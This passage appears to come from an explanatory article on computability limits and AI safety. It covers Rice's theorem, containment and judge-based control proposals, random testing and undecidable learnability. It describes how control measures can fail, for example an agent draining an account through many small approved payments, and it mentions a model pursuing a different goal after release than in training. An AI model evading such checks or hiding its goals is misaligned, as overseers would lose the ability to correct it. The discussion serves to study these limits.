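He then considers systems that rewrite themselves according to some rule. He proves that for many rules no method can tell, for every program, whether rewriting will change its safety status. He wrongly infers from this that even someone who knows the present version is safe cannot work out in advance whether the next one will be. In his own example, a program is safe if it gives a value for every input, and rewriting removes the values for all inputs except 0. Anyone who knows the present version is safe therefore knows the next one is not.

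The inference does hold for some rules. Suppose that a program counts as safe if it answers 0 to input 0, and that the next version gives this answer only if a program stored in the current version stops. Predicting the next version's safety then requires solving the halting problem. But designers partly decide how a system may rewrite itself, and they can choose rules whose effects they can prove.

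### What one can still guarantee

Rice's theorem limits tools meant to judge all programs, but it does not rule out a proof about one program, such as the proof for the seL4 operating system core. Dougherty argues in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) that because of the theorem, guarantees about aligned AI "can never be total", but this is true only of tools meant to judge all programs. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made the same distinction in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

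Some individual programs cannot be proved safe. One example is a program that runs the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory, and does something harmful once the search ends. If set theory is consistent, the search never ends and the program is harmless, but set theory cannot prove that. Nobody would write such a program by accident. The practical obstacle is that a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do and a structure that people can reason about, while a trained network consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

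CSER also suggested that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Many agents now write and run programs as part of their ordinary work, so this restriction would make them less useful. Engineers can still limit what those programs do. An operating system can deny a program network access and stop it after a minute, whatever the program computes. Rice's theorem limits prediction, and blocking an action does not require predicting it. However, a program may still do harm through an action that the engineers did not block.

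Alfonseca and colleagues make the problem harder by requiring a controller to stop every harmful run and permit every harmless one. If the controller may also block some harmless runs, control is no longer impossible, because a controller that blocks everything is safe. The difficulty is then to build a safe controller that still lets the AI do useful work.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no test can determine whether every AI system has a desired property, and propose building systems that have the property from the start. One of their examples is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Nothing in its training ensures that the estimate lies between 0 and 1. Adding a last step that replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1 guarantees this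 for every picture, and the proof does not depend on how the network works. However, this step does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

Melo and colleagues also describe a more general filter. If the model always stops, a second program, the judge, can check each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless standard reply. As long as the judge also always stops, it will approve everything the system produces. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. The judge also has to check more than single outputs, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. For example, if it allows any payment of up to 100 dollars, an agent can still empty an account by making many payments.

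Stopping is therefore central to their proposal. A single run of a network always finishes, but an agent calls the network in a loop that may never end, so they add a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a reward that falls over time, so that the agent eventually loses more reward than it gains by continuing. The counter works whatever the agent's goal is, but the reward works only if the agent pursues it, and alignment researchers are still trying to answer whether a trained system pursues its intended goal.

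Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed stopping makes all other properties of a system decidable, but this is true only if the number of possible inputs is also finite. Programs with fixed loops always stop, yet no method can tell, for each of them, whether it gives 0 for every input. If inputs have L bits, one can check all 2ᴸ of them, but even for black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels that means about 10²³⁶ checks. Melo and colleagues also say that stopping does not make a system aligned and only makes it decidable whether the system is aligned.

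Gumbau Mezquita objects that a check on one finite system does not carry over to the versions it may become by rewriting itself. That is correct if the system's memory can grow without limit. If its memory has a fixed limit, there are only finitely many possible versions and Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not apply to them, although checking them all would be infeasible.

Testers aim for something weaker than certainty. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from those a system will meet in use produce no failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a series of systems in which system number t behaves correctly on inputs 0 to t and wrongly on all others, while the testers check exactly inputs 0 to t. Every system passes its tests despite being unsafe. This works only because the testers choose their inputs in a predictable order.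 Random tests would expose such a system unless the bad inputs hardly ever occur in use.

Random testing has other limits. A failure rate of one in a thousand still means about a million failures in a billion uses. Attackers search for the rare inputs on which a system fails, rather than choosing inputs at random. Melo and colleagues also mention that a model might pursue the intended goal during training and a different one after release. In that case the tests would measure the wrong behaviour.

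### Does the halting problem put a ceiling on AI?

InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", September 2026) relays an argument from the French site Futura that no AI can solve every problem, because any artificial general intelligence is a computing system and no program can answer every halting question. The article concludes that this refutes the "technological singularity", the prediction that self-improving machines will far surpass human abilities.

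No AI can solve every problem, but this does not limit how far AI can surpass people, because people are under the same restriction. By the Church–Turing thesis, a person who calculates by following rules can compute only what a Turing machine can. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's 1948 remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". The claim that human insight goes further would need something like the Lucas–Penrose argument, which does not succeed.

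The proof that the halting problem is undecidable also shows that no program for answering halting questions is the best possible. Suppose a program A answers some of these questions, always correctly, and runs forever on the rest. The program q, built from A as in that proof, never halts on its own text, but A never gives that answer. We can add the answer to A to get a better program, then repeat the step on the new program, without end.

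The article also claims that an AI cannot guarantee that an arbitrary problem has a solution without doing the whole calculation. No program can do this for all problems, but termination tools do it for many.

### A learning problem that set theory cannot settle

In *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), Shai Ben-David and four colleagues described a machine learning problem and proved that the set theory ZFC, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute that the problem has a solution. "Undecidable" in the title means "independent of the ZFC axioms", and the proof does not use the halting problem.

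In the problem, somebody secretly chooses finitely many numbers between 0 and 1 and gives each a probability. The learner sees a random sample of m of them and must name a finite set of numbers whose total probability is at least 2/3. The same m must work for every secret choice, with the learner succeeding at least two times out of three. Returning the sample is not enough, because the probability may be spread evenly over far more than m numbers.

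The problem would be easy with whole numbers. The learner could return every number from 0 up to the largest in its sample of m draws. A further draw lies outside this set only if it is larger than all m earlier ones. Each of the m + 1 draws has the same chance of being the largest, so this happens with probability at most 1/(m + 1).

The numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be listed. But Cantor conjectured that every infinite set of real numbers either can be listed or is as large as the set of all real numbers. If this conjecture, the continuum hypothesis, is true, the numbers between 0 and 1 have an unusual order in which those before any given number can be listed. The learner can then proceed as follows:

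1. Find the number in the sample that comes last in the unusual order, and call it a.
2. Take a list of all the numbers that come before a.
3. Find the number in the sample that is furthest along this list, and call it b.
4. Return a and everything on the list up to b.

The result is a finite set. A further draw lies outside it only if that draw would have taken the place of a or b, which has a probability of at most 2/(m + 1). A sample of 17 is therefore large enough. But if there are far more real numbers than Cantor thought, no learner succeeds with any sample size. Gödel proved in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, and the American mathematician Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it either. Cohen's methods also show that ZFC is consistent with there being enough real numbers to make learning impossible.

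The main criticism of this result is that it allows the learner to be any mathematical function, even one that no program can compute. K. P. Hart showed in the same year that the functions behind the positive answer cannot be Borel functions, a very wide class that includes everything a program could calculate from real numbers. So even if the continuum hypothesis is true, no computer could run this learner. Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, and such numbers can be listed, so the simple method for whole numbers works for them whether or not the continuum hypothesis is true. In 2020 Ben-David and other colleagues proposed a definition of learnability that requires the learner to be computable.
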